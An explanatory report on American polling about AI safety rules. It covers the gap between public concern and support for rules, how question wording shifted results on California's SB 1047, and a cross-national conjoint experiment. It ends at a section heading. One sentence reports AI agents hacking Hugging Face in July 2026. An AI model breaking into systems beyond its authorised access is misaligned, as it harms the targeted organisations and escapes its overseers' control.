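# AI safety rhetoric and the gap between public concern and support for safety measures

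## Concern, support, priority and action: what the gap could mean

American polls have found very different levels of public support for AI safety measures, such as rules requiring companies to test their systems before release. In September 2026, 86% of American adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In August 2024, 46% of likely California voters opposed one safety bill, SB 1047, and 28% favored it, according to Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024). The survey question described the bill mostly in its opponents' terms, and The American Prospect reported that the California Chamber of Commerce, a business group, promoted the poll just before the legislature's final votes.

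Americans may fear AI in general and turn against safety rules when presented with a specific one, but the two polls fit several other explanations equally well. Telling these explanations apart requires looking at what the rules are, who is fighting over them, and what it means for a member of the public to support one. Most of the evidence comes from the United States and may not apply to countries with different parties and legislatures.

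### What counts as a safety measure

The mildest measures only require a company to disclose information, such as its safety plan or an accident, and leave it free to release what it likes. Testing requires more, and an independent audit requires more still, because someone outside the company checks the work. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) quotes Nuala O'Connor, a technology governance expert, who thought both parties might accept independent testing together with reports on companies' safety frameworks and incidents. The Great American AI Act, a bill of June 2026, would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

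Liability instead lets the company choose its own precautions and makes it pay if they fail. SB 1047, which covered only developers who spent more than $100 million on training a model, combined some liability with a requirement to write safety plans against mass casualties and mass damage. According to The American Prospect, California's attorney general could sue if a model caused harm or imminently threatened public safety, and the developer had also either ignored its own plan or written one that fell short of industry best practice.

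Stronger proposals give the government a say over whether a model is released. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before Congress in December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would add licensing, requiring companies to get approval before each release. The FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and allow limits on how fast a developer's models become more capable. Its emergency halting orders would be available almost immediately, but most of its other provisions would take effect after 18 months.

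The most restrictive proposals would stop development of advanced AI. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont has called for a pause, and in September 2026 he unveiled a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

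Preemption, in which a federal law stops the states from making their own rules on a subject, complicates all of this. Several federal proposals have paired it with a new safety duty. The Great American AI Act would freeze state laws on AI development for three years. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let Washington block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Someone who wants strict rules could reasonably oppose either package. The three December bills, however, leave stronger state laws in place.

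"Support for AI safety" can mean support for anything from incident reporting to a permanent ban. A person can want incident reporting and think a ban is absurd, so a poll about one is poor evidence of support for the other.

### Who argues about them

Safety campaigners want binding rules for the most capable AI systems, and many of them cite existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or permanently removes human control over the future. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and many other organizations wrote to Senate leaders asking for mandatory government standards and mandatory independent audits. They also asked the leaders not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones. The signatories included the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which both campaign on catastrophic risk, as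 well as Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies, which usually work on issues affecting consumers, children and families.

Other participants in the debate start from near-term harms such as fraud, job loss, damage to children and higher electricity bills. Some of them see talk of extinction as a distraction, or even as advertising for the companies' products. People in this group are often as keen on regulation as the safety campaigners, but for different reasons, and they may want different rules. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) take the existential danger seriously but argue that campaigners should talk to the public about jobs and children instead.

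AI companies disagree about regulation. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and Google published letters against it, while Anthropic, after winning amendments, wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed it. Every leading company had by then made voluntary safety commitments, so the dispute was largely over whether the state should be able to enforce similar commitments.

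Outright opponents of particular AI rules include business associations, venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz, and some politicians of both parties, but few of them say that AI needs no regulation. When the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) urged California's governor to veto SB 1047, it accepted "an important and appropriate role" for government in reducing AI's risks but said the bill was premature and duplicated federal work. After the veto, the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) called efforts to promote AI safety "critical" but said SB 1047 had "missed the mark" and would have stifled innovation.

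The online argument has turned into name-calling. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) gives "doomer" and "accelerationist" as examples. These labels are a bad guide to who backs which bill, as the signatures on the September letter show.

### From worry to action

Concern here means worry that AI will do harm. Stated support is the share of people who say in a survey that they favor a measure. Salience is how high an issue ranks among the things people care about when they vote, donate or contact a politician. Intensity is how strongly someone holds an opinion, whether for or against. Action is what people do about an issue, such as voting on it, giving money, writing to a representative, or attending a hearing or protest.

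A hypothetical bus driver in Ohio has read about an AI system breaking into a company's computers and is concerned. That doesn't commit her to any particular policy, and she may well oppose a law requiring audits if she thinks government inspectors would never understand the technology. If she instead favors the law when a pollster reads it to her, she counts toward its stated support, although she may not have thought about audits before the call. When asked what matters most to her in the coming election, she names her rent and her mother's medical bills, so AI has low salience for her. Then her employer starts trying out driverless buses, and AI becomes her top issue. A colleague may still be able to talk her out of her view on audits easily, in which case the issue has high salience but her view has low intensity. Even if she becomes certain that audits are necessary, she may do nothing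 because she doesn't know where her representative stands or because she always votes for the same party.

People do not have to move from concern to support to priority to action in that order. A man who campaigns against a data center near his house may care only about noise and his electricity bill, so his campaign is little evidence of whether he worries that AI is unsafe.

Political scientists have found these concepts hard to define and measure. Dennison (2019), in *A review of public issue salience*, described the concept of salience as still underspecified and at times contradictory. Surveys often ask people to name the most important problem facing the country, without giving them a list. Good Authority (2024), a site where political scientists explain their research, points out that the answers may mix up how important an issue is with how badly things are going, and that respondents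 may report what they think other people care about. Surveys can instead ask how important an issue is to the respondent personally, but respondents can then call every issue very important. Because attention is limited, a person who starts to care more about one issue will usually care less about another, which is a reason to prefer rankings to ratings.

Salience, intensity and action tend to go together. *Issue Salience and Public Opinion*, a study of 746 Indiana residents' views on the federal budget deficit in 1988, measured them separately. People who considered the deficit more important also held stronger opinions on what to do about it and were more likely to sign petitions, write letters and vote. This is only a correlation, so the three may still diverge in many people.

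### Four claims that go under one name

People who speak of a gap between public concern and support for safety measures may be making any of four claims. Different evidence is relevant to each.

*Support turns into opposition when the question changes.* On this view, new wording or new information about the same measure is enough to reverse the majority. The clearest test is to split a sample at random, read each half a different description of the same bill and compare the answers. The claim is right if a majority favors the bill under one fair description and a majority opposes it under another. If opposition appears only after a push question, which gives mainly one side's claims before asking for an opinion, the poll is evidence of what a hostile campaign might achieve but only weak evidence of what people thought beforehand.

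The two polls at the start do not test this, because they differ in subject, population (adults nationwide and likely voters in one state) and date as well as wording. Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025) reviewed the survey literature in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* and warned that simple changes of terminology can produce very different answers, and that inconsistent questions make surveys hard to compare. Even a genuine reversal could have two explanations. Respondents might have no settled view and follow whatever cue the question supplies, or they might have a steady view about a trade-off that the first question left out. Asking the same people the same question some weeks later would help distinguish the two, since settled views should change less than improvised ones.

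*People accept a principle and reject the rule that applies it.* Researchers call this a principle-implementation gap, and it need not involve confusion or inconsistency. A voter can want safe AI and dislike a bill because of its cost, because she distrusts the agency that would run it, or because she thinks the federal government should act instead of California. In their letters on SB 1047, the business associations praised the principle and opposed the bill, but their praise may be tactical, and a lobby's letter is not evidence of what the public thinks.

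To confirm the claim, a survey would have to ask the same people about the goal and about a concrete rule, describe the rule's benefits and drawbacks fairly, and find much less support for the rule. Finding that audits, licensing and liability are about as popular as "safety" itself would count against the claim. If nine people in ten endorse a goal and six in ten endorse the rule, there is a real gap, but a majority still supports the rule. It makes sense to say that the public rejects a measure only if more people oppose it than support it.

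*People support a rule but give it little priority and do nothing for it.* In this case, the survey answers are sincere and stable but have no political effect. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that elites and institutions, rather than popular opinion, decide the outcome when an issue has low salience. This explanation would be more plausible if supporters ranked AI low among their priorities, ignored it when voting and never contacted anyone about it. Elections in which AI changed votes, or officials who changed position after hearing from constituents, would count against it. Behavior is better evidence here than self-description, since some researchers doubt that the importance people assign to an issue in a survey predicts their vote at all.

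A low average can also hide a small group that cares a great deal. Political scientists call such a group an issue public, which Ryan and Ehlinger (2023) define in *Issue Publics* as a segment of voters with crystallized attitudes on one topic. They conclude that issue publics exist but are smaller and more particular than earlier scholars had supposed. A poll that reports only where AI ranks for the whole country could easily miss one. Hill (2022) argues that candidates sometimes side with an intense minority over a less intense majority because they can be surer of winning the votes of people who care intensely, so it matters a good deal which side the group is on.

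*The public supports a rule and lawmakers do not pass it.* In this interpretation, the gap lies in institutions. Confirming it requires majority support in fairly worded polls, a bill that failed, and some record of who stopped it. The interpretation would be wrong if fairly worded polls showed no majority, or if legislatures were passing the popular rules.

A bill's failure does not by itself show that the public opposed it. Both houses of California's legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Eight of the state's Democratic members of Congress had urged him to do so, and Andreessen Horowitz had reportedly hired a lobbyist to push for a veto. In Washington, bills can also fail because Congress runs out of time. Seven weeks before the November 2026 midterms, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance of action before the election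 as essentially gone, though a few senators were still trying. A federal bill can also fail because it preempts state law and so loses the support of the people who most want regulation.

Bills sometimes fail because their supporters give them low priority. Good Authority cites American gun control and legal immigration reform as popular policies that failed against opposition from small groups of highly motivated voters. If most supporters of AI rules are lukewarm, a legislator risks little by ignoring them. But a veto or a crowded legislative calendar can also stop a bill whose supporters care very much, so a bill's failure doesn't prove that its supporters were indifferent.

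The popular claim that people fear AI yet oppose AI safety assumes either that support reverses when the question changes or that people accept the principle but reject the rules. It is still unclear whether either is true. If voters do reject the rules, advocates trying to get a safety measure passed need different rules or better arguments for them. But further persuasion would be wasted if voters already agree and care more about other issues.

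## What people say about AI risk and AI rules

Large majorities of Americans told pollsters in 2026 that AI worried them and that the government should do more to control it. Universities, news organizations and polling firms kept finding such majorities even though they worded their questions in many ways, but support for stricter rules ranged from about two-thirds to about nine-tenths.

### Concern, pace and rules

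In the Quinnipiac University Poll that found 86% support for independent safety standards, 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% very and 35% somewhat), and 25% were not. Ninety-one percent thought it important for the United States to establish unspecified "guardrails" for AI. According to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), Quinnipiac interviewed 1,202 adults from September 24 to 27, with a margin of error of 3.5 points, and 81% of them put safety ahead of innovation. The poll came at an anxious time. In July a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the head of Anthropic had since promised to slow development of the most advanced systems.

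Quinnipiac also asked respondents which of four statements about what American AI companies should do came closest to their own view. Thirty percent chose stopping the development of powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% chose slowing down, so more than three-quarters wanted at least a slower pace. The rest chose one of the other two options or had no opinion. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported a poll from the same month that also found Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Because the halt Quinnipiac offered was temporary, its results are weak evidence of what people think about a permanent ban on superintelligence of the kind Senator Sanders has proposed.

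The AP-NORC Center, a joint project of the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, found a lower figure on pace in the same week. Of the 2,140 adults it interviewed from September 24 to 28, 64% thought AI was developing too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*), while 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The two polls don't conflict, because AP-NORC asked about the current pace, whereas Quinnipiac asked what companies should do and included a safety reason in at least one of its options. About eight in ten of AP-NORC's respondents said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

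Reuters and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed registered voters over six days ending October 5. Sixty-two percent worried that AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026). Majorities also thought that the Trump administration (57%) and Congress (54%) were not taking AI's risks seriously enough.

Three other pollsters asked more directly about rules:

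- Navigator, a progressive polling project, found in October that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less. Support for more was up six points since December 2025, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).
- The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,320 adults in June and July whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Sixty-eight percent said too little, 22% about right and 8% too much, according to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).
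- Verasight, a survey company that sponsored its own poll, asked 1,690 adults on June 18 and 19 about particular requirements. Eighty-nine percent supported making companies publish the safety-test results of their most powerful systems, and 89% supported independent review before deployment. Support fell to 80% for letting the federal government block the release of a system "found to pose a risk", according to Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026).

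### Why the totals differ

Support in these polls varies by more than 20 points, but opposition stays between 8% and 12%. In Navigator's poll, 12% wanted less regulation; in Annenberg's, 8% said the government had done too much; in Quinnipiac's, 9% opposed independent standards; and in Verasight's, 11% opposed a disclosure rule.

Much of the difference probably comes from people in the middle. Annenberg offered a middle answer, and 22% chose it. Verasight's disclosure question had two answers in favor and two against, so people without a view had to pick a side. Verasight did allow "not sure" when it asked who should have the final say if the government and an AI company disagree about safety, and 35% chose it. The 89% figure is therefore good evidence that few Americans object to publishing test results, but weaker evidence that nine in ten had a view before Verasight asked.

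The questions also measure different things, so an average of the three results would have no clear meaning. "Too little" is a judgment on what the government has done so far, so Annenberg's figure could fall after Congress passed a law even if nobody had changed their mind about what the rules should be. Navigator's figure for "more regulation" also depends on the rules already in place. Quinnipiac described a requirement, which people could favor whether or not they thought the government had done too little.

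Answers to questions about harm depend just as much on the subject. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives and 34% expected more good. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 45% agreed that using AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person, and 35% agreed that it would make life worse. The mention of science may explain the reversal. Across two surveys, Annenberg asked about AI's likely effect in 13 areas, and medical research was the only one in which more people expected a positive effect than a negative one.

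### Who is concerned, and about what

People's fear of AI is largely a fear of how other people will use it. When Quinnipiac asked which was the greater concern, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Respondents had to choose one, so the 33% leaves out anyone who worries about losing control of AI but worries more about misuse. In the same poll, 73% were concerned about human survival, but the question didn't specify how the threat would arise, and some respondents may have been thinking of a person with a weapon that AI had helped to build.

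More people worry about AI's effect on work than about either. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, while 62% feared it getting out of control. Navigator asked people to pick their top two concerns from a list, and 44% picked a category that combined cyberattacks, scams, dangerous weapons and AI threatening humanity, so the result doesn't show how many were thinking of scams and how many of extinction.

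Majorities of both parties want more regulation, but support is higher among Democrats. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter rules, a gap of 19 points. The gap was 13 points in Navigator's poll (74% and 61%) and 22 in Annenberg's summer survey (80% and 58%). The parties were closer on the pace of AI in a YouGov (2026) poll that ended on June 1, in which 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. By late September, 76% of Democrats but only 54% of Republicans told AP-NORC that it was developing too fast. President Trump's public opposition to a slowdown may have moved Republicans over the summer, but the pollsters used different panels and slightly different wording, and two polls are not enough to tell.

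Naming politicians makes the gap between the parties much wider. In an earlier survey, in February and March, Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, would have handled AI regulation better than Trump. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought so. That 65-point difference was the smallest among the survey's eight policy areas, but the same respondents were only 24 points apart on whether the government had done too little. Agreement between the parties on AI rules might not last if voters came to associate the rules with one party.

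Women are more worried about AI than men. In Navigator's poll, 45% of women were more anxious than hopeful and 21% more hopeful than anxious, while men split almost evenly, 34% to 35%. Among parents, mothers leaned anxious by 25 points and fathers leaned hopeful by eight.

Younger adults expect worse consequences from AI, but older adults are often more eager to restrain it. In Annenberg's summer survey, 47% of people under 30 thought AI's effect on the country over the next ten years would be negative, compared with 30% of those 65 and over. Yet Verasight found that 63% of people over 65 strongly favored publishing safety tests, compared with 47% of those under 30. According to Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, older voters were also more likely than those under 30 to say that the use of AI was moving too quickly. One possible reason, which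 none of these polls tested, is that young people dread what AI will do to their careers but use it and do not want to lose it.

Many people who use or like AI still support regulating it. Navigator found that frequent AI users were more hopeful than anxious, 40% to 26%, but 62% of them wanted more regulation, as did 57% of people who said they love the technology. In Annenberg's spring survey, 43% of those who expected AI's effect on the country to be "very positive" said the government had done too little. The figure was 83% among those who expected a "very negative" effect, so concern raises support for rules.

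### Making people choose between goals

In an ordinary poll, people can favor safety, innovation and low prices all at once, but in a conjoint experiment they have to choose between packages of features that vary at random. Lundgren and Tallberg ran a conjoint experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, and reported it in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* in July 2026.

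Each package was a proposal for regulating AI. It aimed to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation in AI. Either government authorities or technology firms would write the rules, which would apply either nationally or internationally. Respondents compared two packages at a time, such as safety rules from their national government and international, pro-innovation rules from technology firms. They chose the one they preferred and rated each from 1 to 7. They did this nine times, three times each for AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare, after reading a short text on the benefits and risks of AI in that field.

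A single choice like this doesn't show which of the three features decided it. But a computer assigned the features at random, so safety proposals came with government control about as often as innovation proposals did, and the same was true of every other combination. Across 256,302 proposals, the effects of the other features average out. If people still chose safety proposals more often, the stated purpose must have been the reason.

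Respondents favored proposals aimed at safety over those aimed at innovation by 12.5 percentage points. This figure understates the preference for safety because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same purpose, so purpose could not affect the choice. After adjusting for those pairs, respondents chose safety over innovation about 61% of the time, and about 65% of the time in the United States. Both are clear majorities, though well below the 81% in Quinnipiac's poll who put safety first. Inattentive answers probably explain part of the gap, since nearly four in ten respondents failed a demanding attention check and the preferences were slightly stronger among those who passed.

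The other two features had much smaller effects, about three points each. The table gives the results by country, in percentage points. A negative number means respondents leaned the other way.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
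| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0 | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | 3.0 | 1.6 | 5.4 |
| China | 1.3 | 10.5 | −4.0 |

China and India are the only countries where the safety effects are not statistically significant, though they point the same way as elsewhere and fall just short of the usual threshold. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest, but did not test, that people in countries with large AI industries and more growth still to come may give the economy more weight. That is plausible for China and India. On a separate question, Chinese respondents agreed more strongly than those in any other country that AI requires regulation. They cared more about the government being in charge than about the purpose of the rules.

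Within countries, people who saw AI as risky or unpredictable preferred safety more strongly, and left-right ideology made little difference. The preference was 8.5 points weaker among respondents with a high income, a high level of education and a professional or managerial job than among those with none of the three. This comparison was exploratory, meaning the researchers had not committed to it in advance. If the result is confirmed, the people most like legislators and their advisers are less inclined than other citizens to put safety first.

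The experiment tests a trade-off that many polls leave out, but only in the abstract. The phrase "safety against AI harms" doesn't mention any cost, and no proposal mentioned an audit, a license or a fine. Among Americans, the purpose of a proposal had six times as much effect as who would write the rules. They may have had no strong view about who should write them. Or they may have found it hard to judge a rule-maker from a two-word description, and would have objected to a particular agency if it had been named.

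### Whether concern is growing

The best evidence on trends comes from pollsters who repeat a question word for word, and it shows a modest rise in concern at most. In Pew Research Center (2026), 50% of people said in June 2025 that the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel more concerned than excited, and 52% said so in June 2026, a difference small enough to be chance. The share telling Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, to 55%, according to Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026), and then stayed about level through September. Gallup found that attitudes toward AI cooled in 2026 after two years of improvement, most of all among young adults.

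Annenberg tracked changes in opinion among 1,241 people who answered both its spring and summer surveys. The share saying that the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 65% to 68%, which is within the margin of error. In the same group, opposition to new data centers in their area rose by about 12 points. The survey could therefore detect a large change in opinion, but it showed no such change on regulation.

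Monmouth University found that 44% of Americans in 2015 and 55% in 2023 were worried that AI could threaten the existence of the human race. These two figures are comparable and suggest that worry grew over that period. Quinnipiac's 73% is not directly comparable with them, because its question was about being "concerned", not worried, and about human survival, and it came in a survey devoted to AI a few weeks after a run of alarming news. Such details can matter a lot. Reuters/Ipsos got 62% within about a week of Quinnipiac's poll, and that 11-point difference is as large as Monmouth's whole rise over eight years. How much worry has grown since 2023 is therefore unclear.

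### What these polls can settle

None of the 2026 polls finds a majority against a safety measure, even though their wording differs widely, which suggests that changing the question does not always turn support into opposition. Support held when Quinnipiac's question mentioned slower development. It also held in a forced-choice question, where respondents had to pick either careful development or rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten voters chose careful development in December 2025, according to Balara (2025), in *Fox News Poll*.

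Those tests were mild, however, because neither question named a bill or gave its opponents' full case against it, and neither pollster compared two descriptions of the same measure. Some evidence suggests that people's underlying attitudes are fairly stable. When Annenberg compared its panel's answers four months apart, the correlation for AI's expected effect on the country was 0.64, where 1 would mean a perfect match. The correlation for how often people said they used AI, a question about their own behavior, was about the same (0.66). Annenberg did not report a correlation for the question on regulation. The average answer to that question barely moved, but this could happen even if many people switched in opposite directions.

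The polls give better evidence on whether people accept a principle but reject the rule that applies it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 91% called guardrails important and 86% supported independent standards, a fairly concrete requirement with a stated drawback. In Verasight's, 89% supported disclosure and 80% supported a federal power to block releases. Support shrinks as the measures get stronger, but in these polls it remains far above half.

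Respondents, though, heard only a one-sentence proposal. A bill has to name an agency, set penalties and specify whether it overrides state law, and many people have no opinion on these details that an opponent would need to change. When Annenberg asked in the spring whether the federal government or the states should take the lead on regulating AI, 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states, and 33% were not sure.

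## How question wording changes the answer: the polls on California's SB 1047

Pollsters asked voters about SB 1047 at least seven times between May and September 2024, and found support ranging from 28% to 78%. Some of the polls were conducted for the bill's supporters and one for its opponents. Few other AI safety measures offer as good a chance to see whether changing a question's wording can turn support into opposition.

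### The bill and its replacement

SB 1047 would have applied to AI models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train, and to versions of those models that cost more than $10 million to adapt. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers to secure such a model against theft and misuse before training it, build in a means of shutting it down completely, and write a safety plan that included tests for "critical harm". That term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from acts by a poorly supervised model that would be crimes if a person committed them.

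The bill prohibited releasing any covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also required an annual outside audit from 2026, let the attorney general sue, and created a state Board of Frontier Models. Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, amended it on August 15, 2024, after advice from the industry, dropping a Frontier Model Division that would have overseen compliance. The Assembly then passed it 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9, according to Bustamante in the legal newsletter IRIS. Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29. He objected that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them, as quoted in Fortune (2024).

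Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, a weaker bill by Wiener. It applies mainly to developers that train models of the same size and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, but the law sets no standard the plan must meet, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and may not retaliate against whistleblowers. To satisfy opponents, lawmakers removed a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. In September 2026 Newsom signed two more bills that set out a framework for independent audits.

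### Seven polls on one bill

Most of the polling came from organizations that favored the bill or AI regulation in general. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a co-sponsor of the bill, commissioned David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024). Economic Security Project Action, another co-sponsor, commissioned YouGov's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) and announced the result in *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024).

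The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that uses polls to press lawmakers for regulation, ran three polls on its own. It published the first as *New Poll* in July 2024 and the second as *Poll* in August. It then wrote another poll with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, and reported the results in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*. Only the poll by the firm Bold Decision, which Rosenblatt reported and the California Chamber of Commerce promoted, found more opposition than support.

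| Pollster | Backer | Dates in 2024 | Sample | What respondents heard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research | Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm | May 18–22 | 800 likely California voters | Tests and "reasonable safeguards" against catastrophic harm; no objections | 77% support |
| AI Policy Institute | Itself | July 9 | 1,000 Californians | Safety tests and liability; arguments for and against | 59% support, 20% oppose |
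| AI Policy Institute | Itself | August 4–5 | 1,000 California voters | Probably much the same as in July | 65% support, 25% oppose |
| Bold Decision, reported by Rosenblatt | Promoted by the California Chamber of Commerce | August 9–12 | 1,005 likely California voters | A new agency, fines on small startups, companies leaving; no arguments in favor | 28% support, 46% oppose, 26% neutral |
| AI Policy Institute, reported by The American Prospect | Itself | Late August | Californians | Same opening sentence as in July; arguments for and against | 70% support |
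| YouGov | Economic Security Project Action | September 11–13 | 1,136 registered voters nationwide | Almost the same text as in May | 78% support, 12% oppose |
| AI Policy Institute and Dean Ball | Themselves | September 13–14 | 1,018 likely California voters | Audits, a new state board and lawsuits; arguments against and for | 62% support, 25% oppose |

The two polls from early August make the closest comparison. The AI Policy Institute and Bold Decision surveyed the same state within about a week of each other, before Wiener's final amendments. One found supporters ahead by 40 points, and the other found them behind by 18. Margins of error of three to five points cannot explain that difference. The wording is by far the most likely cause, but nobody can say exactly how many of the 58 points it accounts for, because the pollsters recruited different people and neither split a single sample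 at random between the two descriptions.

### The opponents' wording

Rosenblatt began by telling respondents that SB 1047 would create a new state agency "to determine how AI models can be developed". The bill did propose a new agency, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection later used the same term for the Board of Frontier Models. But Rosenblatt overstated the agency's powers, because developers would have written their own safety plans.

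Respondents then read that "small startup companies" might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for not carrying out "orders from state bureaucrats". The Chamber told The American Prospect that this language came directly from the bill, citing its text on penalties. But the bill applied only to companies above its spending thresholds, and The American Prospect noted that the $100 million threshold exceeded the estimated cost of any model then known. Few small startups have that much money. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) lists which developers the bill covered among the points that opponents misrepresented.

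The question ended with a warning that "some say" such regulations could drive companies, investment and jobs out of California. Some people did say this, but respondents were not given the opposing view. The bill also covered anyone doing business in California, so a company could not have escaped it just by moving its headquarters.

Rosenblatt's omissions probably mattered more. The question about the bill does not contain the word "safety" or mention tests, weapons, cyberattacks or the $100 million threshold. Someone who had never heard of SB 1047 could not have learned from it that the bill aimed to prevent mass casualties. Respondents had also just read, in the previous question, that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years. They then had to judge the bill "given everything you just read".

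### The supporters' wording

David Binder Research told voters that developers of the most powerful AI would have to test it before release. If the tests showed that someone could use it to cripple the financial system, black out the power grid, make biological weapons or do similar damage, the company would have to add reasonable safeguards or be held accountable by the attorney general. This summary of the bill's central duty is mostly accurate, but it leaves out the audits, the new board and the size of any penalty. It also includes no objections, and few people would oppose reasonable safeguards against biological weapons without hearing of any drawbacks. Support was 77%, and it rose to 82% after respondents heard more about the main provisions.

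YouGov reused this text almost word for word and added that the legislature had already passed the bill, which may have sounded like an endorsement. Its national sample is also weak evidence of what Californians think. The 80% in the sponsor's headline came from a second question, which asked whether Newsom should sign or reject the bill, with no "not sure" option. On the first question, 12% opposed the bill and 10% were unsure, while 20% wanted Newsom to reject it on the second. Most of the unsure respondents may have chosen rejection when they had to pick, a reluctance that the headline figure does not show.

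The AI Policy Institute's own question was fairer. The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) reproduces the July version in full. Respondents heard that the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken precautions. They then heard supporters' warnings about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and opponents' arguments that the bill would harm innovation, create red tape, push companies out of California and hit small and open-source developers hardest (open-source developers publish their models for others to use and change). The wording still favors the bill, because the dangers supporters describe are vivid while the opponents' objections are abstract. One of the opponents' points, that supporters were "fear mongering", is also more an accusation than a reason to oppose the bill.

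Even so, this poll helps explain the Bold Decision result. The institute's respondents also heard about red tape, departing companies and harm to small developers, yet they favored the bill by 59% to 20%. The proposed new agency, the Frontier Model Division, was the least popular of the eight provisions in the July survey, but 53% supported it and only 13% opposed it. So the standard objections were probably not enough to turn people against the bill. Bold Decision, however, told its respondents as a fact that small companies would face huge fines, and told them nothing about the danger the bill addressed.

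The question that the AI Policy Institute wrote with Dean Ball is the best of the seven. It mentions safety protocols, audits, certification, a new state board and lawsuits by the attorney general, so respondents knew that the bill involved real enforcement. It gives the opponents' argument first, which is that the bill could concentrate power in the AI industry by harming open-source AI. Supporters again cite cyberattacks and biological weapons. The question's main weakness is that many voters have probably never heard of open-source AI and would struggle to weigh a threat to it against a biological weapon. It also refers to "large AI models" without giving the cost threshold, which if anything lowers support for the bill.

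Support led by 37 points on that question. When the same respondents heard a fuller set of arguments, 54% agreed more with supporters and 28% with opponents. In a further question that also named each side's backers, the lead shrank to 15 points, 48% to 33%. These figures suggest that a fuller debate would have made the contest closer, but they don't measure a fall in a single opinion, because agreeing with an argument is not quite the same as supporting a bill.

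### Opinions formed during the interview

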